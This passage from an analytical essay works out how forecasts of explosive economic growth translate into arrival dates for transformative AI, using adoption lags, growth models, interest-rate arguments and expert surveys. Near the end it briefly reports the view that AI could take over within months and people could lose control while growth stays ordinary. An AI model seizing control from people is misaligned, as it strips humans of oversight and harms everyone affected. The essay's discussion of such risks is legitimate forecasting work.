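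Spending adds to growth only while it is increasing. If companies spent the same huge amount every year, output would be higher, but the spending would add nothing further to its growth. A sharp cut would reduce growth, even if the AI systems already in use were making people more productive.

### Models that connect automation to growth

Several models estimate the delay from how automation unfolds instead of taking it from history. The best known is Davidson's compute-centric model. Its main inputs are how much computation it takes to train AI that can do every cognitive task, how much less is enough for AI that can do 20% of them, and how quickly spending grows and chips and algorithms improve. His best guess is that going from 20% to 100% will take about three years. For example, if full automation needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as 20% automation, and the supply grows twentyfold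 each year, the transition takes about three years.

Those three years separate two levels of capability, so a forecaster has to add the delays in adoption to get a growth path. Davidson expects unlimited cognitive labour to raise output fourfold. If that gain took three years to arrive, growth would average 59% a year. If it took ten years, growth would average only 15% and might never pass 30% unless new machines and inventions raised it further. Growth could therefore miss the 30% milestone even if full automation came three years after partial automation.

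Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) simulates each step from AI investment to economic output. One part calculates how much effective compute the economy gets from its investment in chips and research. Another converts that compute into the share of tasks AI can do and the number of AI workers available to do them. The last calculates output, some of which pays for more AI. Users choose settings such as how easily AI work can replace human work, how much it costs to expand capacity quickly, and how much compute full automation needs.

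GATE gives a different growth path for each combination of settings, so it has no single forecast of when growth reaches 30%. Growth can accelerate in the model because automation raises output, which pays for more automation. AI takes over tasks under a simple rule based on compute, with no managers delaying the decision. An imaginary planner runs the economy to maximise people's consumption over time and, in the standard version, knows how AI will develop. This planner would start building data centres well before most companies would. The costs of expanding quickly slow the planner down, but the simulated delay is probably still too short. GATE also leaves out technological progress unrelated to AI, so its growth figures aren't directly comparable with the world's 3%.

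Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu's *Explosive growth from AI automation* reviews arguments instead of calculating a single growth path. A sudden wave of automation could raise output greatly in a short time, and growth could stay high afterwards if firms kept adding AI workers. If firms increased AI workers and machines by 30% a year, output could grow by about 30% a year even without new inventions, as long as nothing else ran short. Erdil and Besiroglu judged most of the nine objections they considered unlikely to be decisive, but they left open how quickly automation could happen. Their review therefore gives more support to the possibility of reaching the milestone than to any particular delay.

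Progress inside AI companies might also accelerate without much effect on the economy, as Cunningham and colleagues point out. They ask whether better AI speeds up AI research enough for progress to keep accelerating without more researchers or computing power. Their condition is:

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of algorithms on capability > 1

They estimate the return to research at about 1, because algorithms and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They put the effect of algorithms on capability at about 6.5, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests of AI systems. For the product to exceed 1, each extra point on the index must make research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Even if Anthropic's staff went from no benefit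 to the fourfold gain they reported over those 16 points, research productivity would have risen only about 9% per point.

This calculation is very rough, and Cunningham and colleagues think the benefit per point is rising. But their distinction between narrow and broad capabilities matters more for the conversion. AI might become excellent at improving algorithms, where a computer can quickly check the results, while staying mediocre at most other work. Progress in AI research would then accelerate long before GWP did. Cunningham and colleagues say there is little direct evidence on how much a given improvement in AI raises GDP, and their calculation assumes nothing about how fast firms adopt AI, so it does not project economic growth over time.

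Wachter and Wachter derive a growth path from the size of productivity boom that would justify technology companies' spending. The boom would make the AI sector about 2.7 times as productive, with a 50% chance of it occurring in each year of a two-year window. Average growth would then rise from 2% to 7%, according to Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming*. That is far below 30%, even though the model has no frictions and therefore no adoption delay. The companies may also be wrong about their future profits.

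None of these models measures the output lag as the conversion defines it. If the deployment lag runs until AI does a large share of all work, three years seems a reasonable central estimate for the output lag, with a range from zero to ten. Three years allows time to build some of the factories and power stations that the new workforce needs. The lag could be zero because growth could pass 30% while AI is still spreading, and it could be ten years if bottlenecks persist. This range is a judgment about cases in which growth reaches 30%, and a forecaster should give a separate probability that it never does.

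### Nordhaus's tests

If the lags are this uncertain, economic signs that appear before growth takes off would help. The economist William Nordhaus proposed seven tests for such signs in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). One concerns what people buy, and the other six concern how the economy produces things. The table shows his results from an earlier version of the paper, which used US data up to about 2015, and how the Stanford Digital Economy Lab rated similar evidence in July 2026.

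| Sign of a coming takeoff | Result on data to about 2015 | Rating in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending shifts towards fast-improving products | Negative | No rating |
| Capital easily replaces labour | Ambiguous | No rating (hard to measure) |
| Productivity growth rises | Negative | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income rises | Positive | Strong |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | Negative | No rating (could go either way) |
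| Information capital's share of all capital rises | Positive | Mild to strong |
| The accounts miss more and more productivity growth | Negative | No rating (hard to measure) |

Capital's share of income could give the longest warning. In Nordhaus's simulation, growth passes 20% a year when about 80% of income goes to the owners of capital. The American share was about 40% and had been rising by roughly half a percentage point a year. At that rate, it would reach 80% in about 2100. Even if it rose by two points a year, it would take 20 years. But if AI learned to do most jobs within a few years, the share could jump at about the same time as growth, leaving little warning.

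The Stanford researchers add indicators such as interest rates and electricity generation, for a total of 12. They rate two as strong evidence of transformation, four as mild and six as neutral, and see no decisive evidence overall. To rate an indicator, they simulate how it might have moved after 2019 if its trend had stopped in 2010. An actual value higher than 80% of the simulated values counts as mild evidence, and one higher than 95% counts as strong.

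This method makes it fairly easy for an old trend to count as new evidence. Both strong ratings, for capital's share of income and for the share of software and research in business assets, come from increases that began before 2019. Output and productivity, which matter most for the milestone, are rated neutral. Six of the 12 indicators are rated mild or strong, whereas about two should be by chance even with no transformation under way. But many of the indicators tend to move together, so the excess is only weak evidence.

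### Interest rates

Interest rates could give much earlier warning, because they depend on what people expect. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that people who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now, so borrowers have to offer them more. People who expect AI to kill everybody also have little reason to save. Either belief should therefore raise real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. In its simplest form, their rule is:

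r = ρ + g/σ

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is how strongly people prefer to have things sooner, g is the growth rate of consumption, and σ measures how willing people are to shift consumption between years. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 1% gives an interest rate of 2%, and growth of 30% gives 31%.

Long-term bonds should react well before such growth starts. If investors expected 20 years of 1% growth followed by ten years of 30% growth, today's 30-year real interest rate would be the average real rate over the whole period, or about 11.7%. Rates have not risen to anything like that level. When Chow and his co-authors first made the argument, 30- to 50-year real rates were low, which they took to mean that either transformative AI was far away or markets were badly wrong.

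The argument is much weaker if investors are unsure. The next table uses the same assumptions but varies the probability of the ten explosive years. If those years don't happen, growth stays at 1%.

| Probability of explosive growth | 30-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 2.3% |
| 50% | 4.1% |
| 90% | 8.3% |
| 100% | 11.7% |

A 10% chance of explosive growth raises the interest rate by only a third of a percentage point, because money is worth most to people in the futures where they stay relatively poor. Government borrowing or a change in central bank policy could easily have a larger effect. So low rates are good evidence that investors aren't confident of explosive growth within 30 years, but they don't show that investors consider it very unlikely.

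Interest rates might even fall in response to AI progress. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examined US government bond yields around 30 major AI releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases that led forecasters on Metaculus to expect general AI sooner. In the simplest model, this would mean that good news about AI made investors expect less growth or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome, which seems odd.

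Other explanations are that AI might shift wealth towards people who save a lot, or make government debt safer by improving public finances. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes a model in which growth rises from 2% to 11% while the interest rate on safe assets falls to near zero. Chow and colleagues also acknowledge exceptions to their rule. If AI leads to wonderful new products, people might want to save so that they can buy them later.

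The Stanford tracker's rating for the ten-year real interest rate had risen from neutral to mild by July 2026. That rate covers only the next ten years, so it provides little evidence about explosive growth in the 2060s or 2070s. A very large rise in 30-year rates without an obvious cause would deserve attention, and could come decades before the milestone. But investors have no independent way of seeing the future, and many read the same AI forecasts as everyone else.

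## Working the conversion with numbers

If we allow ten years for deployment and three for output, 30% growth in 2075 would imply that transformative AI arrives in 2062. Kokotajlo's date of 2037 is 25 years earlier because he used Roodman's original curve, chose a different milestone and subtracted no lag.

### Kokotajlo's calculation

In *How Roodman's GWP model translates to TAI timelines*, Kokotajlo estimated that GWP on the median simulated path reaches ten times its 2019 level around 2040, give or take a year. He put the 2037 level lower on the graph by about one ninth of the distance between 1,000 and 1,000,000. Because the vertical scale is logarithmic, one ninth of that thousandfold range is a factor of 10^(1/3), or about 2.15, so GWP slightly more than doubles between 2037 and 2040.

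Cotra's definition of transformative AI can be used to convert this doubling into an arrival date. As Kokotajlo quotes it, if somebody develops transformative AI in year Y, the economy more than doubles by year Y + 4. A three-year doubling that starts in 2037 meets this definition, but so does a four-year doubling, which starts in 2034 on the smooth curve. The definition also mentions a tenfold acceleration in growth, to about 30% a year, which the curve reaches around 2041. The definition can therefore give any date from 2034 to 2041, and a one-year error in the ruler measurement could turn a three-year doubling into a four-year one.

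This step subtracts the deployment lag, because Cotra's doubling assumes that people already use the system, but people in the projected economy still have to adopt it. A ten-year lag would move the date from 2037 to 2027.

About 20% of the simulated paths reach near-infinite output by 2040, and 10% by 2037. On the median path, Kokotajlo's date for transformative AI is ten years before the explosion, so he subtracted ten years from these dates too. This gave a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2030 and a 10% chance by 2027. He described the subtraction as "perhaps-too-hastily extrapolating backwards".

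On a smooth curve, it is correct to subtract a fixed number of years from the explosion date, because the time between the doubling and the explosion depends only on B. Moving B two standard errors either way changes the result only slightly, putting the start of the three-year doubling between 8 and 11 years before the explosion. Random shocks are a bigger problem, because a path might grow at an ordinary rate until the early 2030s and then explode in 2037 after a run of favorable shocks, with nothing unusual happening in 2027. The early dates also look unlikely now. A three-year doubling starting in 2027 would require average growth of 26% a year, and the IMF projects 3.4% for 2027.

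Kokotajlo did not trust the result either. Because growth keeps falling short of the model but could speed up at any moment, he wanted a later median and a much wider spread. He would put more probability on later dates but keep some on the next few years, rather than delay every date by twenty years, which would rule out an early arrival.

### A grid of dates

The next table shows Davidson's three median dates for 30% growth minus a total lag of 2, 10 or 30 years. The three dates assume growth of 7%, 3.5% and 2% in 2020.

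| First year of 30% growth | 2-year lag | 10-year lag | 30-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2043 | 2041 | 2033 | 2013 |
| 2075 | 2073 | 2065 | 2045 |
| 2110 | 2108 | 2100 | 2080 |

Varying the growth date changes the estimated arrival date by up to 67 years, while varying the lag changes it by up to 28 years. A forecaster with limited time should therefore spend more of it on the growth date, even though only the lag involves AI.

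One of the nine dates, 2013, is impossible because the best AI systems that year could label photographs but could not do a remote worker's job. As of late 2026, there is still no good evidence that any system meets Cotra's definition, so if growth reaches 30% in 2043, the total lag can be at most about 16 years.

Cutting the lag to 16 years would remove the clash between the two numbers without explaining it. Lags of 30 years come from periods such as the electrification of factories, when economies took decades to double. At 3% growth, GWP grows about 2.4-fold in 30 years. On Roodman's smooth curve, it grows about 26-fold in the 30 years before growth reaches 30%, so a 30-year lag would require firms to leave a very profitable system unused throughout that expansion.

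One of the main causes of long lags would also be much weaker in such an economy. American manufacturers were slow to electrify partly because their old factories still worked. But if the stock of buildings and machines doubles every three years, at least half of it is less than three years old. Most firms could install the new technology as they expanded, without scrapping much.

### Measuring the lag in doublings

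An alternative is to measure the lag by how much the economy grows while people adopt the technology. Thirty years at 3% growth is 1.28 doublings of GWP. The growth formula converts doublings back into years:

lag in years = 6.1 × (2^(0.55k) − 1)

Here k is the number of doublings, 0.55 is B, and 6.1 is the number of years between 30% growth and the explosion.

| Lag at 3% growth | Doublings of GWP | Lag just before 30% growth |
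|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.09 | 0.2 years |
| 10 years | 0.43 | 1.1 years |
| 30 years | 1.28 | 3.8 years |

With a growth date of 2043, the longest lag now puts the arrival of transformative AI in 2039 instead of 2013. The converted lags are the same for growth dates of 2075 and 2110, because the last few years before 30% growth look alike on all three curves, so the longest lag gives arrival dates of 2071 and 2106.

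This solves the arithmetic problem, but it assumes a gradual takeoff driven by partial automation. Four years before growth reaches 30%, output on the curve is already growing at about 18% a year. If only AI can raise growth that far, weaker AI must have caused most of the increase before transformative AI arrived. If growth instead stays near 3% until a very capable system spreads, the economy is still growing slowly for most of the lag, and ordinary years are a better unit than doublings. But in that case the smooth curve is wrong about the decades before the milestone, so it is a poor basis for dating the milestone.

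Some delays also last just as long however fast the economy grows, because courts still have to hear cases and people still have to learn to trust a system with their health. Suppose ten of the 30 years are fixed in this way and the other 20 shrink as growth speeds up. The total lag is then 12 to 16 years, depending on which part comes first, and a growth date of 2043 implies that transformative AI arrives between 2027 and 2031. This is only an example, but a mixture of fixed and shrinking delays seems more realistic than either kind alone.

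### Subtracting one distribution from another

A forecaster who is unsure about both the growth date and the lag should use a distribution for each, rather than subtract one best guess from the other. The usual method is to draw a growth date and a lag at random, subtract the lag from the date, and repeat many thousands of times. The grid is a small version of this. Suppose the three growth dates have probabilities of 20%, 50% and 30%, and the three lags have probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%. These weights are for illustration only, and they assume that growth eventually reaches 30%. If the lag doesn't depend on the growth date, the probability of each cell is the probability of its growth date times the probability of its lag. The date 2065, for example, gets 50% × 50%, or 25%.

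The impossible date has a 5% probability. Removing it and scaling up the other probabilities to total 100% is a simple case of conditioning, which means updating a distribution on what has already happened. The last column of the next table also accounts for slow growth in 2026, by assuming that such a year is one fifth as likely on the path to 2043 as on the other paths.

| | No conditioning | Without 2013 | Also counting slow growth |
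|---|---|---|---|
| 30% growth in 2043 | 20% | 16% | 4% |
| 30-year lag | 25% | 21% | 24% |
| Transformative AI by 2050 | 33% | 29% | 19% |
| Median arrival | 2065 | 2065 | 2073 |

Removing 2013 makes both the early growth date and the long lag less likely, because either could be wrong. Slow recent growth is then evidence against the early date in particular, which makes the long lag more likely again. This second adjustment is valid only if the original weights ignored recent growth. A forecaster who gave 2043 only 20% because the world is growing slowly has already used that evidence.

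Conditioning works less well inside Roodman's model, where future growth doesn't depend on recent growth. If GWP is about a quarter larger than in 2019, keeping only the simulated paths that match this level delays the explosion by about four years. But without shocks, those paths would still grow by about 8% next year.

The growth date and the lag are probably not independent either. For a given capability date, faster adoption brings growth sooner, so short lags should go with early growth dates. If the 2-year lag is paired with 2043, the 10-year lag with 2075 and the 30-year lag with 2110, transformative AI would arrive in 2041, 2065 or 2080, a range of 39 years. The reverse pairing gives 2013, 2065 or 2108, a range of 95 years.

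Treating the growth date and the lag as independent tends to exaggerate the uncertainty. Suppose the growth date has a standard deviation of 20 years and the lag has one of eight. Subtracting an independent lag gives a capability date with a standard deviation of 21.5 years. But if the capability date and the lag are independent, their variances add up to the variance of the growth date, so the capability date has a standard deviation of only 18.3 years. The second assumption makes more sense because it follows the order of cause and effect, although very capable AI might also speed up its own adoption.

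### Conditioning on AI progress

Forecasters can condition on AI progress as well as on growth. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Kokotajlo now leads, did this after METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the increase. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast, and kept only the simulated paths in their model that matched this speedup.

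Their target was the superhuman AI researcher, roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers without AI. The median date on the paths that matched was February 2027. When they also required AI to have sped up progress by a factor of 1.2 in May 2026, the median moved later, because the speed-up then grew more slowly between May and November than on most of the paths they had kept.

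Even under Kokotajlo's August settings, the most aggressive in the group, fewer than 4% of the paths had shown this much acceleration by November. The February date therefore depends on a small, unusual set of paths. Lifland and colleagues accept that something in their model was wrong but have not settled what. When an observation is this surprising, it is usually safer to change the model than to trust the few paths that fit.

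### Running the conversion forwards

A forecaster can also run the conversion forward, by starting with a forecast of AI capability and adding the lags to get the growth dates it implies. Comparing those dates with the curve is a useful check because capability forecasts mostly do not use GWP.

In August, the AI Futures Project described a simple way to predict when AI could replace a company's programmers. Kokotajlo's central guesses were that AI already made programmers twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed doubled every five months, and that replacing them would take a twentyfold speed-up. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of spring 2028. If AI made programmers only 1.04 times as fast, close to the lowest value he considered possible, the same calculation would give spring 2030.

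For the conversion, a forecast has to concern something close to Cotra's virtual worker. One such forecast, in the November update, gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. According to *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), a Forecasting Research Institute panel of experts and practised forecasters gave a median of 2050 for AGI. This panel's AGI has to beat the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical work, for at most five times what a human costs. Few firms would want it at five times the cost, so its deployment lag should be a little longer. If its price halved every year, it would match a human's after just over two years.

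As of February, Metaculus forecasters expected "weakly general AI" in 2028. That is a lower standard than Cotra's, so adding lags to it gives only the earliest dates to expect. The *State of AI Report 2026* predicts AGI in 2027 but, as Lee points out, doesn't define it, so nobody can tell which lag to add.

| Capability forecast | 30% growth, 2-year lag | 10-year lag | 30-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
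| AI for all white-collar work, end of 2027 (Lifland and colleagues) | 2029 | 2037 | 2057 |
| "Weakly general AI", 2028 (Metaculus) | after 2030 | after 2038 | after 2058 |
| AGI, 2050 (Forecasting Research Institute) | 2052 | 2060 | 2080 |

The panel's forecast fits a growth date of 2075 if the lag is 25 years, which is long but possible. It doesn't fit 2043, because growth would then reach 30% seven years before AGI. The AI Futures forecast fits 2043 with a lag of about 15 years. It fits 2075 only if growth takes 47 years to reach 30% after AI can do every office job. Unless something explains so long a lag, either that forecast or the 2075 date is wrong.

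The forward calculation can also easily include the chance that growth never explodes. The middle of the AI Futures range is a 50% chance of such AI by the end of 2027. With the illustrative weights above, there is a 75% chance that the lag is ten years or less. Davidson puts the chance that growth explodes once sufficiently advanced AI exists at more than a third. Multiplying the three gives at least a 12% chance of 30% growth by the end of 2037. The true figure would be somewhat higher, since AI that arrives slightly later could also lead to 30% growth by then if the lag is shorter. Explosive growth within about a decade is therefore far from certain, even with very early AI dates.

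The capability forecasts are too uncertain to settle which growth date is right. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for replacing programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August he gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, and by November he and his colleagues all thought it likely in 2027. They cite the METR report as the biggest reason for the latest change. But Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders can't check it. The expert panel answered in April and May, before the report existed.

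In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi agrees that forecasts should move earlier but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. The AI Futures dates assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. A forecaster who expects companies or governments to slow it should add that delay before adding any lags.

The forward calculation is harder to apply to Christiano's latest view. He used to expect growth to accelerate before the point of no return, but according to thezvi he now thinks AI could take over within six to 12 months. Mother Jones describes forecasts that short as outliers even among people who worry about such risks. If he were right, people could lose control while GWP was still growing at about 3% a year, and a growth date found by adding normal adoption lags would be of little use.

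## Deciding what the growth trend can constrain

Explosive growth by a given date can come about in two ways. Either sufficiently capable AI arrives early enough and causes it, or it happens without such AI. The probabilities have to add up:

e = a × c + u

Here e is the probability of explosive growth by the date, a is the probability that AI arrives early enough to cause it, c is the probability that such AI causes it, and u is the probability of an explosion without AI. The equation holds whether or not Roodman's curve is right, and regardless of what made growth accelerate in the past. Any three of the terms determine the fourth.

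### What a growth forecast implies about AI

Solving for the AI term gives a = (e − u) / c. Because c can't be more than 1, a can't be less than e − u. A growth forecast therefore sets a lower bound on the probability of AI, provided the forecaster knows how likely other causes are. It sets no useful upper bound by itself, because a can be large if c is small.

Suppose three forecasters all give explosive growth a 10% chance and think that only AI could cause it:

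| Chance that AI causes an explosion (c) | Implied chance of AI (a) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 1/3 | 30% |
| 0.15 | 67% |

The forecasters agree completely about growth, but the third thinks AI is nearly seven times as likely as the first does. Nobody could tell from the 10% alone which forecaster gave it.

An upper bound on a requires a minimum value for c. Somebody who is sure that c is at least 1/3 can conclude that a is at most 30%. Even then, the bound covers only AI that arrives early enough to affect growth by the forecast date. If growth takes 20 years to respond, a growth forecast for 2100 doesn't limit the chance that AI arrives between 2080 and 2100. Cotra's best guess was a 70% chance of human-level AI by 2080 and 80% by 2100, which leaves a 10% chance for that period.

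The lower bound can reveal inconsistent forecasts. For example, Davidson's adjusted version of Roodman's model, with his preferred settings, gives a 10% chance of explosive growth by 2036. If only AI could cause the explosion and the total lag were 13 years, there would have to be at least a 10% chance that transformative AI existed by 2023. It didn't, so either the 10% is too high or the lag must be shorter. With a lag of two years, the forecast would require at least a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2034.

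### Davidson's two answers

Davidson gives a probability of more than 10% for explosive growth this century, the product of one probability above 30% and another above a third. This is a minimum, so it is consistent with the best guess of about 30% in an appendix to the same report. The appendix also uses a slightly different definition of explosive growth, in which growth in output per head stays above 30% for more than ten years.

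The appendix fills in every term of the equation. Davidson puts the chance of a virtual worker by 2080 at about 45%, and the chance that it leads to explosive growth at about 60%. If no such AI arrives, he gives an explosion a 2% chance. The total is:

45% × 60% + 55% × 2% = 28%

All of these inputs are uncertain. The 60% is the product of an 80% chance that AI workers would tend to cause an explosion and a 75% chance that no unexpected bottleneck prevents it. Davidson says he would have picked 75% if he had chosen the number directly, which would raise the total to about 35%. He adds that on a different day his answer might be as low as 15% or as high as 60%.

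The appendix derives its growth forecast from a forecast of AI. If we work backwards, subtracting the 1% from other causes and dividing by 60%, we recover the 45% that went in and learn nothing new about AI. That 45% rests mostly on Cotra's work, so citing Davidson's 30% as separate economic evidence for her forecast would count her forecast twice.

### Why the curve can't supply the date

To learn about AI from growth, a forecaster needs a value of e that doesn't already depend on a view about AI. Roodman's curve looks like a good source because it uses no data on AI.

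Davidson objects that such models assume the feedback loop that broke around 1880, so we shouldn't trust their predictions unless AI restores it. If he is right, the curve describes growth once the loop is running. To turn it into a probability of explosive growth by 2075, a forecaster must first estimate when the loop will restart, which mostly means estimating when AI will arrive.

Under the growth formula with Roodman's value for B, an economy takes about 46 years to go from 3.5% growth to 30% once the loop is working. If AI restores the loop in 2040, growth reaches 30% in about 2086, and if AI restores it in 2060, in about 2106. The forecaster chooses the AI date, and the formula only adds 46 years to it. Even the 46 years are doubtful, because a firm can copy an AI worker much faster than a family can raise a child. Davidson expects a virtual worker to bring explosive growth within years,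 not decades.

A forecaster can reasonably take an outside view and extrapolate the growth trend without relying on a theory of what drives it. Growth has slowed before and then recovered, for example in the thousand years after 1 CE, so it may return to the trend for reasons nobody can foresee. But this approach weakens the other half of the argument for an AI date. The main reason for thinking that only AI could cause an explosion is the theory of the broken loop, and a forecaster who sets that theory aside to extrapolate the trend can't then use it to rule out other causes.

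They could still rule them out one by one. But economists in 1600 would probably have ruled out everything they could think of too, and Davidson doubts they could have imagined the industrial revolution.

The same problem affects Kokotajlo's example of predicting fuel use from global temperatures, since any good temperature forecast already includes a forecast of fuel use. If anything, his comparison makes the growth curve seem more informative about AI than it is. People have been burning coal and oil throughout the recent warming, so the temperature trend partly reflects a trend in fuel use. But AI has contributed almost nothing to twelve thousand years of economic growth. Using that record to predict when transformative AI will arrive is more like using temperatures from before the first coal mine to predict when people would start burning coal.

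### Steady growth doesn't rule AI out either

The opposite argument starts from growth over the last century instead of the last twelve thousand years. World growth has been about 3% a year for a long time, so it will probably stay there until 2100, and transformative AI will therefore not arrive this century.

The growth trend can put an upper limit on the probability of transformative AI if AI counts as transformative only once it has driven growth to 20–30% a year, as in the summary of Davidson's report from Open Philanthropy. Under that definition, transformative AI always comes with explosive growth, so its probability can't be higher than the probability of explosive growth.

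Under any other definition, transformative AI could arrive without explosive growth. Suppose explosive growth has a 1% chance and only AI could cause it. If c, the chance that transformative AI leads to explosive growth, is 1/3, this allows a 3% chance of transformative AI. If c is 5%, it allows a 20% chance. Cotra's wording is one of these other definitions, because it doesn't require anyone to have used the system. Kokotajlo also rejects inferring from stalled growth that there is no transformative AI, since growth may follow AI by years.

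The methods behind the forecast of steady growth also leave out the possibility of machines that replace workers, so we can't use them to estimate how likely such machines are. Davidson looked at papers that project GWP to 2100 and found that most of them assume that technology improves at a constant rate and take future population from outside sources, often the United Nations. The papers he saw used only data from after 1900, and often only from after 1950. These methods are sensible if the rest of this century resembles the last one.

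Models meant to explain technological progress don't give much support to steady 3% growth either. In most of them, growth stays constant only if one parameter has exactly the right value; otherwise it speeds up or fades. Davidson prefers models in which growth slows this century because the number of researchers grows more slowly. If he adds AI that can replace those researchers and other workers, the same models predict explosive growth. So forecasting slow growth depends on a view about AI just as much as forecasting an explosion does.

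### What economists expect

Economists' forecasts could still be informative, because economists can take AI into account when they answer. In a 2018 survey that Davidson uses, experts expected world output per head to grow by 2.1% a year until 2100, on average. None of them gave average growth above 6% even a 10% chance. Davidson considers this the best evidence against explosive growth from people who expect the recent trend to continue.

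The expert survey has some weaknesses. The organisers showed the experts growth rates for 1900–2000 but not the longer record, and didn't ask about extreme outcomes. The experts rated their own expertise at 6 out of 10. An average growth rate can also hide a late explosion: 70 years of 2% growth followed by ten years of 30% growth averages only about 5% a year.

A newer survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), covers advanced AI directly. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the researchers collected forecasts of US growth from 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 forecasters with excellent track records and 401 members of the public. The survey described three levels of AI capability in 2030. In the most advanced, "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and a capability counts only if the AI is as cheap and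 reliable as a person. Economists gave this scenario a 14% chance on average.

The table shows the median forecasts of annual US growth in 2045–49, first with no assumption about AI and then assuming rapid progress. The last column gives the range from the median 10th percentile to the median 90th.

| Group | No assumption | Rapid AI progress | Range with rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
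| Track-record forecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

Even the AI experts' forecast is far below 30%. When Karger and colleagues combined the economists' individual answers, including their uncertainty, they found a 10% chance of growth above about 8.4% after rapid progress. The economists' c for explosive US growth in 2045–49 must therefore be below 10%. Multiplying it by 14% gives a chance below 1.4% that AI arrives by 2030 and growth is explosive in 2045–49.

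Combining the economists' growth forecast with somebody else's c would be a mistake. With Davidson's c of 60%, a 1.4% chance of explosive growth implies only about a 2% chance that AI arrives in time. But the economists themselves gave such AI a 14% chance of arriving by as early as 2030. They expect little growth mainly because they doubt that AI would raise it much.

This fits the survey by Karger and colleagues, in which different views about the economic effects of very capable AI explained more of the disagreement over long-run outcomes than different views about how fast AI will improve. Erdil and Besiroglu are much closer to Davidson's view and give roughly even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if AI can broadly replace human labour.

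It is less clear whether the economists expect a small effect or a late one. They most often explained modest growth by slow and uneven adoption, citing electricity, cars and personal computers. But their median growth forecast under rapid progress rises only from 3.3% for 2025–29 to 3.5% for 2045–49. If delay were the main obstacle, it should rise by much more over those 20 years. If deployment took ten years and the effect on output three more, the effect of AI that arrived in 2030 would be visible by 2043. The forecasts are therefore more consistent with a low c, or with lags much longer than 13 years.

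These forecasts deserve some weight, but they don't determine the value of c. Only 121 of the 4,866 experts the researchers contacted ended up in the final sample. The survey also covers only one country and two five-year periods, so an explosion in 2060 would fall outside it. Nobody has observed an economy with AI like that in the rapid scenario, so economists have no data on one.

Economists in a more recent survey sound more optimistic. According to 聯合新聞網's *金融時報調查：未來10年AI帶動全球經濟 不致造成大規模失業* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, the Financial Times asked 94 economists about the next ten years, and 54% expected AI to raise growth and productivity markedly in many or nearly all G20 countries. The report doesn't define a marked rise. It also cites World Bank figures showing that global productivity growth fell from 1.4% a year in the 2000s to 1.1% in the 2010s, with about 0.8% expected this decade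 unless technology changes dramatically. Compared with 0.8%, an extra half a percentage point would be a marked rise, but it would still leave the world far from the milestone.

### Is there a precedent?

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the 2025–26 survey results, reports a more general objection. Several economists doubted that a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, because none ever has.

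The long-run trend is most useful against objections of this kind. Davidson points out that a rule that growth stays within its observed range would have failed when growth reached 0.3% and again when it reached 3%.

Karnofsky makes a similar case about the burden of proof. He first thought forecasts of transformative AI this century were too wild to accept without extraordinary evidence, because the world doesn't change that fast. He now thinks economic history as a whole makes that reaction much less convincing. He uses Roodman's projection to judge how much evidence AI forecasts need, rather than as his main forecast of when transformative AI will arrive.

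This defence prevents a sceptic from setting e close to zero in the equation just because growth has been steady. Suppose someone studies AI directly and arrives at Davidson's 45% probability of AI by 2080, with a c of 60%. If steady growth proved that e was at most 1%, they would have to cut the 45% to less than 2%. The long-run record removes the reason for the cut, so the forecast returns to 45%, but no higher, because a precedent for faster growth isn't evidence that AI is coming.

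Most doubts about Roodman's data do not undermine the defence either. The ancient figures are so uncertain that growth may have been roughly constant from 5000 BCE to 1500 CE. If so, growth did not accelerate smoothly, but it still rose tenfold around the industrial revolution, which is enough to show that such rises can happen.

The growth trend doesn't show that another tenfold rise in the growth rate is due. Growth took about 6,400 years to go from 0.03% to 0.3%, and then about 500 years to reach 3%. If the time had shrunk by the same factor again, the next tenfold rise would have taken about 40 years, and growth would have reached 30% in the 1940s.

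A forecaster can get an outside view of AI without using growth. In an earlier report, Davidson estimated the probability of human-level AI using only how long people had been trying to build it, how much research and computing power they had invested, and the fact that they hadn't yet succeeded. His best guesses were 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100. The choice of comparable cases is debatable and the numbers date from 2021, but the method is directly about AI rather than economic growth.

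### Fast AI progress and ordinary growth

By late 2026, AI had improved a great deal while world growth stayed at about 3%. A forecaster might lengthen the lag, lower c, or change neither.

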